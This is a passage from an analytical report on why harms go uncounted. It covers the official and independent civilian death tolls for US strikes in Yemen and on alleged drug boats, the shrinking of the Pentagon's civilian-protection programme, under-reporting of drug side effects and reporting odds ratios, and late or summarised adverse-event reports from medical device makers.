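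The tolls for the three strikes on both lists are almost the same, but this confirms less than it seems to, because the two counts probably share a source. The Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World reported that Houthi-affiliated media gave a toll of 68 dead and 47 injured soon after the Saada strike, and that the Houthis had earlier claimed 80 dead and 170 injured at Ras Isa. The official figures, published more than a year later, differ from these by a single injury. US assessors visited none of the three sites and relied on intelligence, imagery and open-source reports. Airwars took its Saada toll from Yemeni civil defence crews. The match therefore does not prove that exactly 68 people died at Saada, but it suggests that officials who accepted a strike also accepted the local toll, whereas in Iraq and Syria they often settled on a much lower one.

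The totals for the whole campaign are much further apart. Airwars counted 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents, while the department acknowledged 153 deaths in three incidents, or about 68% of the deaths but only 10% of the incidents. The department's lower tolls for the strikes it accepted account for two of the 71 deaths between the totals. The other 69 come from about 27 incidents that the department has not accepted, which killed an average of 2.6 people each, compared with 51 for each accepted strike.

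The 68% is far higher than the roughly 17% that the coalition acknowledged in Iraq and Syria, but it depends almost entirely on two strikes, Ras Isa and Saada. For the other strikes, officials acknowledged 5 deaths and Airwars counted at least 72, which puts the share at 7%. Officials also accepted a smaller share of incidents than the coalition, which accepted 22%. If the same number of people had died in many small strikes, the official total might have been very small.

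Large strikes are easier to prove because they leave more evidence. Airwars lists 81 sources for Saada. Amnesty International spoke to people who had seen the wounded in hospital, and identified bomb fragments at the site as American. Two or three deaths in a family home seldom get that much attention. The department has not explained why it accepted these three cases before any others, but their size probably helped.

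Airwars had published its figure of 224 by mid-2025, when Middle East Eye (2025) reported it, and still used it in August 2026. Two other independent groups reached similar figures. The Yemen Data Project, which tracks air strikes in the country, counted at least 238 civilians killed. The Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights, whose staff visited several of the sites, counted 208, according to Brown University's Costs of War project. The official total is 64% to 74% of these three figures. The groups may have relied on some of the same local reports, so their counts may not be fully independent of each other.

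Some of the missing incidents may still enter the official count. On 1 February 2026, almost nine months after the ceasefire, the US military's Central Command was still assessing 15 reports from Yemen, all from non-governmental organisations. Africa Command, whose part of the report covers only Somalia, had three open. If all 15 Yemen reports match incidents on Airwars' list and involve the average number of deaths for unaccepted incidents, accepting them all would add about 38 deaths and raise the official share to about 85%. The coalition's record gives little reason to expect that, since it accepted only 2.5% of the cases it assessed in the three months examined earlier. Even if all 15 were accepted, at least 12 of Airwars' incidents would be neither accepted nor under assessment, and officials do not say whether they rejected these or never examined them.

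The accepted list omits one of the campaign's best-known strikes. In a leaked Signal group chat, senior US officials celebrated its destruction of a residential building. *Trump's Bombing Campaign in Yemen Killed 95 Civilians in One Week* reports that the Yemen Data Project attributed nine civilian deaths to the strike. Officials knew about it, so a gap in the strike log cannot explain the omission. The strike may be one of the 15 open cases, which the department does not name.

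Airwars had referred all three accepted cases to the military. Officials might have examined them anyway, since Central Command was already making inquiries about Saada after the strike. But outside organisations had sent in every Yemen case that officials accepted or kept open. A small strike that no organisation documents therefore has little chance of being counted.

### The boat strikes

A death can also be missing from the count because officials do not classify the victim as a civilian. In September 2025 US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the administration said were carrying drug traffickers. The attacks killed more than 120 people that year, and more than 220 by August 2026, according to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026), an article in The Intercept. The official count for 2025 includes none of the 2025 boat deaths (CBS News, *U.S. military operations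 killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026).

The government's reasoning depends on its definition of a civilian casualty, which covers only civilians "who are protected as such" and excludes anyone who lost that protection by taking part in hostilities. The Department of War describes the boat campaign as strikes against "narco-terrorists" who threaten the United States. It refers readers to the law of war's categories of "civilians" and "combatants" next to its finding of no civilian casualties, but does not apply those categories to any particular boat. The implied argument is that the people on board were lawful targets, so their deaths are outside the scope of the report.

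Critics reject the classification. Turse writes that the administration has offered no evidence for calling the dead narcoterrorists, and that experts describe the strikes as extrajudicial killings or murder. If the critics are right, all of the 120 or more deaths belong in the report, which would raise the official total for 2025 from 153 to at least 273, an increase of 78%. The deaths excluded by this classification outnumber those in all the unaccepted incidents in Yemen.

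Even if the government is right about the law, the number is zero only if everyone killed on the boats was in the category the government describes. According to Turse, a senior officer on the Joint Staff said in a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the first attack, on 2 September, may have been victims of human trafficking. That possibility might not meet the "more likely than not" test, but the department describes no assessment of the attack, so readers cannot tell whether anyone applied the test.

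Better detection would not add these deaths to the count, because the military already knows about them. In Mengesha and colleagues' funnel, the last filter, scope, excludes them. Mistaken identity also kept deaths out of the count in Iraq and Syria, but there new evidence about a victim could correct the record. Here the administration has applied one label to the targets of a whole campaign. The department also does not report how many people were killed on the boats, so a reader who disagrees with the label cannot use the report to calculate a different total.

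### The civilian-protection programme

The procedures behind the 2025 count came from reforms that followed the revelations about the war against ISIS. In August 2022 the department adopted a plan of 133 actions under 11 objectives, with a deadline of September 2025. Several of the reforms addressed faults that Khan and the RAND researchers had found. A December 2023 instruction bars units from assessing events in which they were directly involved. If a report lacks a date or place, assessors should try to get it from the person who sent the report. They should also search for matching strikes over a suitably wide area and period. The plan included a shared database for standard records of each case. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Lloyd Austin had ordered, was to train and advise the people doing the work.

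The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that officials had made progress on all 11 objectives by February 2025. It also found serious problems that predated any cuts. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified staff, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. User testing showed that the database was still unusable. The Joint Staff had not set the minimum standards the plan required for assessments, such as a standard list of questions.

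In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed closing or greatly shrinking the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced no decision by April 2026, but the civilian protection programme shrank anyway. The steering committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for the database, and many staff left or moved to other jobs. The Center went from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). *Empty Seat* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that staff across the whole programme fell from nearly 200 to about two dozen. The Center had cost $7 million a year, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025).

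In *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, Rose and Allam (2026) report that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme and that a partial restoration is possible. In *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) cites defense officials as saying that the Center's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents, including the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people.

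The loss of the database may matter less than it seems. The commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) linked this to the database, which it said could have been used to check such reports. But testers had found the database unusable, and it could only have helped once someone had gathered the evidence to put in it.

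Turse's headline is also misleading about the Center's AI assistant, which does not judge whether a strike killed civilians. The Department of War describes it as a prototype that helps staff analyse data about the civilian environment during operations. In an Army exercise, it cut the time staff needed to validate such data by 97%. The department gives no figure for accuracy. The tool may help commanders avoid harm, but no published evidence yet suggests it finds deaths that assessors missed.

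The Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* states this more strongly, as a finding that the Pentagon is breaking the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department does comply because it has appointed the responsible official and the Center still has full-time staff. The Inspector General was not persuaded, because the law also requires the official and the Center to carry out specific tasks.

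### Did the cuts lower the count?

None of this shows how the cuts affected the number of deaths recorded. The Inspector General examined whether offices had carried out the plan, and did not estimate how many deaths they missed. Comparing the years before and after the cuts would not show the effect either, because the full programme never operated. The Yemen campaign began just as the programme was being cut. The Center still advised Central Command's assessors on which local organisations were reliable sources, and it planned to send them extra staff, but the campaign ended before it could. No one knows whether a fully staffed programme would have accepted four incidents or 30.

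The cuts may also have increased the harm itself. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who said the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. If they are right, losing it could raise the number of deaths while lowering the reporting rate, so the official count could stay steady despite the increase.

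The department now has fewer people for the tasks that add cases to the record, such as interviewing witnesses and reopening old files as Africa Command did for El Burr. The 15 open Yemen cases should give some indication of how much the loss of staff matters. The next annual report will also have to cover the 2026 war in Iran, and the programme has about an eighth of its former staff.

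## Side effects of medicines: why most are never reported

Doctors face fewer obstacles to reporting harm than the military assessors, who judged strikes by their own side and could rarely reach the site. A family doctor whose patient develops a rash after starting a new tablet can examine the patient, has little to lose by reporting it, and only has to fill in a form. Most side effects still go unreported, so an undercount can be very large even when hardly anyone is trying to hide the harm.

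### From patient to regulator

Drug companies test a new medicine on a fairly small, selected group of patients. Their trials can miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear, or that mainly affect elderly people and people who take several drugs. After approval, regulators look for these through *spontaneous reports*, a form of passive reporting in which patients, doctors and pharmacists send in a report when they suspect that a medicine has done harm.

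A patient first has to notice a symptom and connect it with the medicine. Many countries let patients report suspected side effects directly, as the Netherlands has since 2003, but a patient may instead tell a doctor, or nobody. A doctor who is told then decides whether the suspicion is worth reporting to the regulator, a national reporting centre or the manufacturer.

Some countries require doctors to report side effects. In the United States, doctors and patients generally have no such duty for drugs, but manufacturers do. A company that learns of a serious reaction not listed on the drug's label has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though companies do not always meet such deadlines. The duty covers only reactions the company hears about, so making it stricter would not bring in cases that doctors mention to no one.

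### The 94% estimate

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries that had measured under-reporting. Researchers in these studies searched intensively for side effects, for instance by asking doctors to note every suspected reaction over a short period. Hazell and Shakir then calculated the share of these side effects that had never reached the official reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%.

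Intensive searches miss some side effects, so the true unreported share could be higher. But they also pick up mild, familiar reactions that a regulator has little need to hear about. Serious reactions were reported more often in some settings. In general practice, the median unreported share was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% for serious reactions. Nineteen studies looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the kind a doctor might be expected to recognise, and their median was 85%.

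Because the results vary so much, nobody can correct a count by multiplying it by a standard factor. If a regulator has 100 reports of a side effect, a reporting rate of 18% implies about 560 cases and a rate of 2% implies 5,000. Half of the studies found rates outside that range.

The estimate is also old, since all of the studies date from 2006 or earlier, when online forms and direct reports from patients were much less common. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still gives a reporting rate of 6% to 10%, but takes it from earlier research. Newer work tends to be narrow. For example, *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports with active surveillance for one glaucoma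 treatment and one brand of artificial tears. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* states that no current estimate exists for professionals or patients in that country. The 94% figure is strong evidence that most side effects go unreported, but it is a poor guide to the present reporting rate for any particular drug.

### Why people do not report

In 1976 the British drug-safety specialist William Inman listed attitudes that stop doctors from reporting side effects. His list became known as the "seven deadly sins", and later researchers added to it. García-Abeijon and colleagues used the extended list to sort the findings of 65 studies of health professionals in 36 countries. The table gives the most common reasons, and its last column shows the average share of respondents who gave each reason in the studies where it came up.

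| Reason | What it means | Share of studies | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what to report or how, or believing that only serious reactions count | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, delay, forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that any medicine on the market is already known to be safe | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
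| Insecurity | Believing it is nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was to blame | 34% | 34% |
| No form | Having no reporting form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Legal worries | Fear of involvement in a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 28% | 24% |

Diffidence and insecurity both come from misunderstanding what regulators want. Regulators ask doctors to report suspected side effects, because one doctor can seldom prove that a drug caused a symptom, whereas a central office can compare hundreds of cases. A doctor who waits for proof applies a stricter test than regulators require, much as the coalition's assessors did when they wanted to see dead civilians on video.

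Legal worries rank fairly low among the reasons given, but surveys may understate them, since people find it easier to admit to being busy than to fearing a lawsuit. Response rates were also as low as 16%, and none of the studies described the people who did not answer. Doctors who don't report side effects may well ignore surveys too. Only three of the 65 studies compared professionals who had reported a side effect with others who had not. The rest recorded only the reasons people gave, which may differ from what actually stops them from reporting.

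Patients give similar reasons for not reporting. Many do not know they can report, assume doctors will do it, or think the side effects of an approved drug must already be known. Better-educated patients are more likely to report, so direct patient reporting may add cases but still leave poorer groups under-represented.

If ignorance and lethargy are the main causes, training and easier forms ought to help. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) is a review of 15 studies of attempts to increase reporting. It was published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The best-supported method combined a teaching session with a reminder card and a reporting form. Across five studies, it tripled the number of reports (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9 times). Reports of previously unknown reactions, which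 regulators need most, rose nearly fivefold, though that estimate is even less precise. In a single study, adding questions about side effects to the discharge form that hospital staff complete roughly doubled reports.

Shalviri and colleagues rate this evidence as low-certainty. The evidence was too weak to tell whether financial incentives, letters, or links to the form in electronic patient records worked. Every study took place in large hospitals in rich countries. None counted false reports, so some of the increase could be poor-quality reports. García-Abeijon and colleagues say the effect of training fades, so someone has to keep repeating it. If 6% of side effects are reported to begin with, tripling that rate still leaves 82% unreported.

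### Comparing one medicine with the rest

A database of side effects contains no record of the people who took a drug and felt fine, so it cannot give the risk of taking that drug. Analysts instead compare the drug's reports with those for all other drugs. Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, did this for diclofenac, a common painkiller, and severe allergic reactions. They used 17,399 reports that the Dutch reporting centre, Lareb, received in the 1990s. For men and women together, the numbers are:

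| | Severe allergic reaction | Any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Diclofenac | a = 30 | b = 512 |
| All other drugs | c = 91 | d = 16,766 |

The *reporting odds ratio* is:

(a / b) / (c / d) = (30 / 512) / (91 / 16,766) ≈ 10.8

A ratio of 1 would mean that severe allergic reactions were as common among the diclofenac reports as among the others, so a ratio of 10.8 is a reason to investigate.

The ratio can be right even when most cases are missing. Call the reporting rates in the four cells r_a, r_b, r_c and r_d. Then:

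recorded ratio = true ratio × (r_a × r_d) / (r_b × r_c)

Suppose that doctors report 5% of ordinary reactions to most drugs, but are twice as likely to report a reaction if the drug is diclofenac and three times as likely if the reaction is a severe allergic one. For diclofenac, they then report 30% of severe allergic reactions and 10% of ordinary ones. For other drugs, they report 15% and 5%. The correction is (30 × 5) / (10 × 15) = 1, so the recorded ratio equals the true one. Van der Heijden and colleagues proved that this holds in general, so underreporting cancels out whether it affects all reports, one drug or one type of reaction.

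A reporting rate peculiar to one *combination* of drug and reaction does not cancel. If a newspaper story about diclofenac and allergies doubles r_a to 60%, the recorded ratio doubles to 21.6, though the drug is no more dangerous. Van der Heijden and colleagues give hair loss as a real example. Chemotherapy often causes it, but patients and doctors accept it as part of treatment and rarely report it. The antifungal drug terbinafine causes it much less often. However, many people take terbinafine for unsightly toenails and don't consider better nails worth losing hair, so these cases reach Lareb relatively often.

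The true ratio is also limited because it compares only people who suffered at least one side effect. If a drug causes heart attacks and many rashes, the rashes increase b and lower the ratio for heart attacks. A drug with many side effects can therefore look safer on each of them.

### Publicity and novelty

Dutch data show how publicity can affect these ratios. Non-sedating antihistamines, a common type of hay fever tablet, can in rare cases disturb the heart's rhythm. Early in 1998 the Dutch government stopped over-the-counter sales of two of them for this reason, and the press covered the decision widely. In *Non-sedating antihistamine drugs and cardiac arrhythmias*, De Bruin, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002) calculated a reporting odds ratio of 1.37 before 1998 (interval 0.85 to 2.23), which was too close to 1 to count as a signal, and 4.19 from 1998 (2.49 to 7.05).

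De Bruin and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase to publicity, which seems right. Publicity may have raised the ratio above its true value, or it may have corrected a ratio that was too low. Before 1998 many doctors had presumably never heard of the link and did not think of the hay fever tablet when a patient complained of palpitations.

In March 2007 the Dutch consumer show *Radar* told about two million viewers that statins, which lower cholesterol, might have worse side effects than people thought. A second broadcast mentioned that viewers could report side effects to Lareb. Patients sent in 251 reports about statins in the four months from March, compared with 30 in the four months before, according to *Media attention and the influence on the reporting odds ratio* (van Hunsel, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2010). Patients' reports about all other drugs rose only from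 303 to 353.

The raw count rose eightfold, but the odds ratios hardly moved, because viewers reported statin side effects of nearly every kind, and an increase that affects the whole drug cancels out in the ratio. Of the eight complaints the programme mentioned, only muscle pain (34% to 44%) and joint pain (10% to 19%) made up a clearly larger share of statin reports afterwards. Reports of memory problems rose from 4 out of 154 to 16 out of 251, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance. The antihistamine coverage had concerned a single reaction, which is probably why it distorted the ratio so much more.

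New drugs get extra attention even without news coverage. Reports tend to climb until about the second year after launch and then fall, even if just as many people take the drug, a pattern called the Weber effect. A regulator who compared raw counts would conclude that a two-year-old drug was more dangerous than an equally risky ten-year-old one. The odds ratio removes this distortion if doctors report all of the new drug's side effects more readily, but not if they are watching for one in particular.

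### Rofecoxib and the problem of common harms

On 30 September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, after a trial showed that long-term use nearly doubled the risk of heart attack or stroke. About 20 million people had taken it, according to the Center for Progressive Reform (2005), an American policy group. David Graham, a senior scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, told the Senate that between 88,000 and 139,000 Americans had suffered a heart attack or stroke as a result. Nobody could identify which cases the drug had caused, so the figure is an estimate of excess cases that depends on the size of the added risk.

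Spontaneous reports are badly suited to detecting a drug that makes a common illness more common. Suppose a million older people take a painkiller for a year, 10,000 of them would have had a heart attack anyway, and the drug doubles the risk. There are now 20,000 heart attacks, and the drug caused half of them. But a heart attack in a patient in their late sixties with high blood pressure is not unusual, so each doctor has little reason to suspect the painkiller. In the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe for AI incidents, these cases fail at attribution, where a harm is linked to its cause, so a shorter form or a stricter duty to report would not bring them in.

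If the same drug had instead caused 20 cases of a disease that normally strikes one person in a million, doctors would probably have suspected it quickly, even though it would have harmed 20 people rather than 10,000. HealthDay's *FDA Whistleblower Warns of Cox-2 Risks* reported that Graham made the same point about rofecoxib, saying that a raised risk produces many more cases when the underlying illness is common. Passive reporting is therefore weakest for common illnesses, where a drug can harm the most people.

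To detect a rise in a common illness, researchers need to compare people who took the drug with people who did not, which a trial does directly. In 2000 a Merck trial called VIGOR found more heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib than among those on naproxen, another painkiller. Since nobody in the trial took a placebo, Merck could argue that naproxen had protected the heart. Placebo-controlled trials could have settled the question sooner. BioCentury's *Vioxx rofecoxib* (2009) describes a later analysis that pooled 30 of them, with 20,152 patients, and found that the increased risk was visible by June 2001, three years before the drug's withdrawal.

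Health records allow a similar comparison without a trial. Graham led a study of 1.39 million patients of the American health provider Kaiser Permanente, including 26,748 who had taken rofecoxib. It found that high doses tripled the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death. KFF Health News reports in *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* that Graham's supervisors called the results "too preliminary" for a conference in August 2004 and recommended peer review first, or a presentation alongside an alternative FDA view. The FDA had the evidence by then, but its publication was delayed.

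Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, re-examined old European data as if they were arriving year by year. The link between rofecoxib and heart attacks appeared in the health records four years before it appeared in the World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports. However, the researchers knew which drug and which illness to look for. A regulator in 2000 would have had to search through thousands of such pairs, many of which would have set off false alarms. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, used cruder data, hospital-wide totals, and found that heart attacks at two Boston hospitals rose and fell with the use of rofecoxib and a related painkiller, celecoxib. This is weaker evidence, because such totals cannot show whether the patients with heart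 attacks were the ones taking the drugs.

### Alarms and raw counts

People who run spontaneous reporting systems reply that the systems are designed to raise an alarm, not to measure how common a side effect is. A few well-described cases can be enough for that. Kant, van Hunsel and van Puijenbroek (2022), in *Numbers of spontaneous reports*, give the example of the AstraZeneca and Janssen Covid-19 vaccines. Doctors in several countries reported patients with both blood clots and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The combination was so unusual that a handful of cases per country was enough for regulators to identify a very rare side effect.

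The defence works well for rare and distinctive harms. A reporting rate of 6% may be adequate for such a system if the drug has enough users, since 6% of 500 cases is still 30 reports. The defence is weak for heart attacks, which are neither rare nor distinctive, and a database with so many missing cases can't be used to say how many people a drug has harmed.

A report does not prove that a medicine caused harm. By the end of June 2021, Lareb had received more than 100,000 reports of health problems after Covid-19 vaccination, from about 15.5 million doses. That is about one report for every 155 doses, but it does not mean that one dose in 155 did harm. Many reports described the brief fever or sore arm that vaccines commonly cause, and others described illnesses that would have happened anyway. When a country vaccinates millions of people within six months, some of them will have a stroke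 within a week of a dose by coincidence.

Analysts allow for coincidence by comparing the number of reports with the number of cases they would expect without the vaccine. If 100 people in the vaccinated group would normally have had a stroke within two weeks, 20 reports of stroke are no cause for concern. Ninety reports are less reassuring, because some cases will have gone unreported and the true number may well exceed 100. Kant and colleagues therefore treat a count that only comes close to the expected number as support for suspecting the vaccine.

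A count of suspected side effects can leave out most of the true reactions to a drug and include many events the drug did not cause, so it is not even a lower bound. The total could be too low or too high, and more reports alone will not show which.

### Searching health records routinely

After the rofecoxib case, Congress ordered the FDA in 2007 to set up a system to search actively for side effects. The system, Sentinel, draws mainly on insurance claims, which record diagnoses, treatments and prescriptions whether or not anyone suspected a side effect. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, insurers and health providers keep their own data, run the FDA's analysis program on it, and send back only the results, with patients' identities removed. In October 2025 the system was receiving new data on 138.7 million people (Sentinel Initiative, 2025). Because the data include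 people who took a drug and had no trouble, the FDA can calculate the risk per user, which it can't do from spontaneous reports alone.

The FDA mostly uses Sentinel to check suspicions that arose elsewhere. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes a doctor's published report of one infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. FDA staff used Sentinel's claims data to find out how often children took such drugs and how often low blood sugar followed. They then changed the drugs' labels based on this and other evidence.

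The FDA has also begun to search Sentinel for side effects that nobody has suggested, and had done so for eight products by December 2025. The searches have mostly found what trials had already shown. Two produced statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both after an initial look. It is too early to say whether these searches would catch another case like rofecoxib. Overall, FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025) lists 784 completed analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 labelling changes and one product withdrawal.

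Claims data contain little clinical detail, so the FDA has added a network that links claims to electronic health records for more than 25 million people. Claims also miss a side effect when the patient puts up with it or stops taking the tablets without telling anyone. Patadia and colleagues recommend health records for events that doctors document consistently, such as those that put people in hospital. Spontaneous reports remain the better source for odd or milder complaints that never lead to a bill.

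It is still unsettled how Sentinel will be run in future. In March 2026 the FDA announced a stopgap contract with Sentinel's current operator, Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, according to Govly's *Award for Sentinel System Bridge Contract Services* (2026). The agency wants its own staff to take over analyses that contractors now do.

### The FDA's new reporting database

The FDA has rebuilt its passive system. In August 2025 it began publishing reports about drugs daily instead of quarterly, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *FDA Begins Real-Time Reporting of Adverse Event Data* (2025). On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is to replace seven databases that together handled about 6 million reports a year on products ranging from drugs and medical devices to pet food. The FDA expects to save about $120 million over five years and says that a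 single system will remove blind spots.

Those blind spots mostly affect how the agency sees reports it already has. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the launch does not change what companies have to submit, and nothing in the announcement gives a busy doctor a new reason to report. Faster publication may help outside researchers spot warning signs sooner. The public will also see reports sooner, and CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* points out that the FDA has not made clear how it will check their credibility in real time.

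## Medical devices: what happens when manufacturers must report on themselves

US law generally doesn't require doctors to report side effects, but it does require medical device manufacturers to report harm. If a company learns that one of its infusion pumps gave a patient a dangerous overdose, it has 30 days to tell the FDA. It can't skip the report because it is short of time, as a doctor can, but it is responsible for recording the evidence against its own product.

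### What a company must report

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the federal rules. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again, including near misses such as a ventilator that stops while a nurse is standing next to it. Events caused by user error, bad design or bad labelling also count. The deadline shortens to five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

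Importers and some health facilities must also report, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily, according to MedTech Dive. But manufacturers submit more than 95% of reports (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

A typical case starts when a patient or nurse complains to the manufacturer. The company's staff investigate and decide whether the device may have contributed to the harm, or whether a fault that did no harm could be dangerous if it happened again. If they decide neither is true, the company need not report it. *FDA fails to protect Americans from medical device industry*, from the Washington think tank CEPR, criticizes the system for relying on "reliably good behavior from device makers".

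If the staff decide to report, they classify the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction, describe what happened and choose standard codes for the problem. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*, it planned to replace MAUDE in May 2026 with AEMS, its new combined system. The agency relies on these reports a good deal. In a study described by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, 44 of 93 FDA safety warnings about devices started with direct reports of this kind. But a report is only a suspicion, so, as with medicines, the number of reports is not a lower bound on harm.

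### How late the reports are

Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues tested how well manufacturers keep to the deadline, in a study that The BMJ published in March 2025. They took 4,432,548 initial reports that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022. For each one, they counted the days from the date when the company said it had learned of the event to the date when the FDA received the report. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, gives these results:

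| Time from the company's awareness to its report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group said in a press release that companies sent over 1.2 million reports after the deadline, but that figure includes the reports in the table's bottom row, some of which may have been on time. By the companies' own dates, about 600,000 reports were late, or 16% of those with usable dates. Two thirds of the late reports took more than six months.

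The late reports included 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries. Companies seem to have reported deaths somewhat faster than other events, since about 7% of death reports were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those for high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those for low-risk devices.

These figures may make the companies look more prompt than they were. MAUDE doesn't show which events had the five-day deadline, so a report that took three weeks counts as on time even if it was due within a week. The companies themselves supply the date they learned of an event, and the count starts from that date, so it leaves out any earlier delay by the patient or hospital.

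Three manufacturers, with 13 devices, accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. Becton Dickinson accounted for 25.2%, Medtronic for 19.5% and Dentsply for 10.1%. If those reports had all been on time, about 7% of all reports would have been late instead of 16%. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the three companies are unusually careless, because large companies with widely used devices also have more events to report.

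Late reports also tend to arrive in batches. Schneider describes a glucose monitor that accounted for 7% of all late reports, or roughly 42,000. Its manufacturer sent punctual reports steadily throughout the period, but sent all the late ones in the month when it recalled the device. The monthly count would have surged, although the events were older. Everhart said in AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) that such bunching suggests companies are holding on to information, "maybe not in a nefarious way".

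A Becton Dickinson spokesman told MedTech Dive that the late reports came from a review of 2 million service records, going back to 2018, that the company conducted after an inspection in March 2020. He said the reports were not customer complaints that the company had delayed.

If that is right, the company's roughly 150,000 late reports came from an active search. Without the inspection, it might never have sent them, and its reporting would have looked much more punctual. Even so, its earlier procedures had left reportable events in its own files, unreported to the FDA, for up to two years. Other manufacturers may have similar events in service records that nobody has reviewed.

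Everhart and colleagues could not measure those cases, because their data contain only events that a company eventually reported. Suppose two companies each learn of 1,000 reportable events. One reports them all, 200 of them late, and has an on-time rate of 80%. The other reports 100 promptly and ignores the rest, and has an on-time rate of 100%. The 71% is therefore the share of reported events that companies reported on time, and the share of known events that they report at all could be much lower.

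### Summary reports

For almost two decades, the FDA kept some reports out of MAUDE. Its alternative summary reporting programme, which began in 2000, let manufacturers apply for an exemption from the usual public reports and instead send the agency a periodic list of injuries and malfunctions. The exemptions eventually covered about 100 devices, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Obscure FDA device reporting exemptions draw patient and provider concern*.

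Surgical staplers, which close wounds and seal tissue inside the body, were among them. A surgeon comparing staplers in MAUDE would have seen only the incidents companies filed in the normal way. If a manufacturer had instead listed hundreds of misfires in a quarterly spreadsheet, its stapler could have looked safer than a rival's with a few dozen public reports.

Companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017 alone, according to agency records that KFF Health News obtained for *Hidden Harm*. A database that only the FDA could open held more than a million reports spanning about 15 years. By then the agency had revoked most of the exemptions and was moving to a system in which companies also filed a public summary. Anyone who wanted details of the incidents behind a summary had to make a freedom-of-information request, which could take up to two years to answer.

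An FDA spokeswoman said the programme had let staff review events more efficiently without reducing the quality of the information they received. That is plausible for a regulator with thousands of near-identical reports of a known fault. But it doesn't help a surgeon choosing a stapler or a researcher checking whether the FDA has overlooked a pattern. The public record undercounted harms that had been reported to the FDA.

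The FDA ended the programme in 2019. In May of that year, it told breast implant makers to report every event individually, according to Medtech Insight's *Breast Implant-Makers Now Required To File Individual Reports On Each Adverse Event*. But it still allowed another kind of summary report. In August 2018 it had begun to allow quarterly summaries of malfunctions for roughly 90% of devices, including artificial hips and replacement heart valves, Medical Xpress (2018) reported. Companies could not use these summaries for deaths or injuries.

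*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in The BMJ that found the FDA also continued to grant exemptions it never made public. According to the study, manufacturers had come to rely more on summary reports, many of which contained little information. In 57% of them, the company described an event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 11%, it wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

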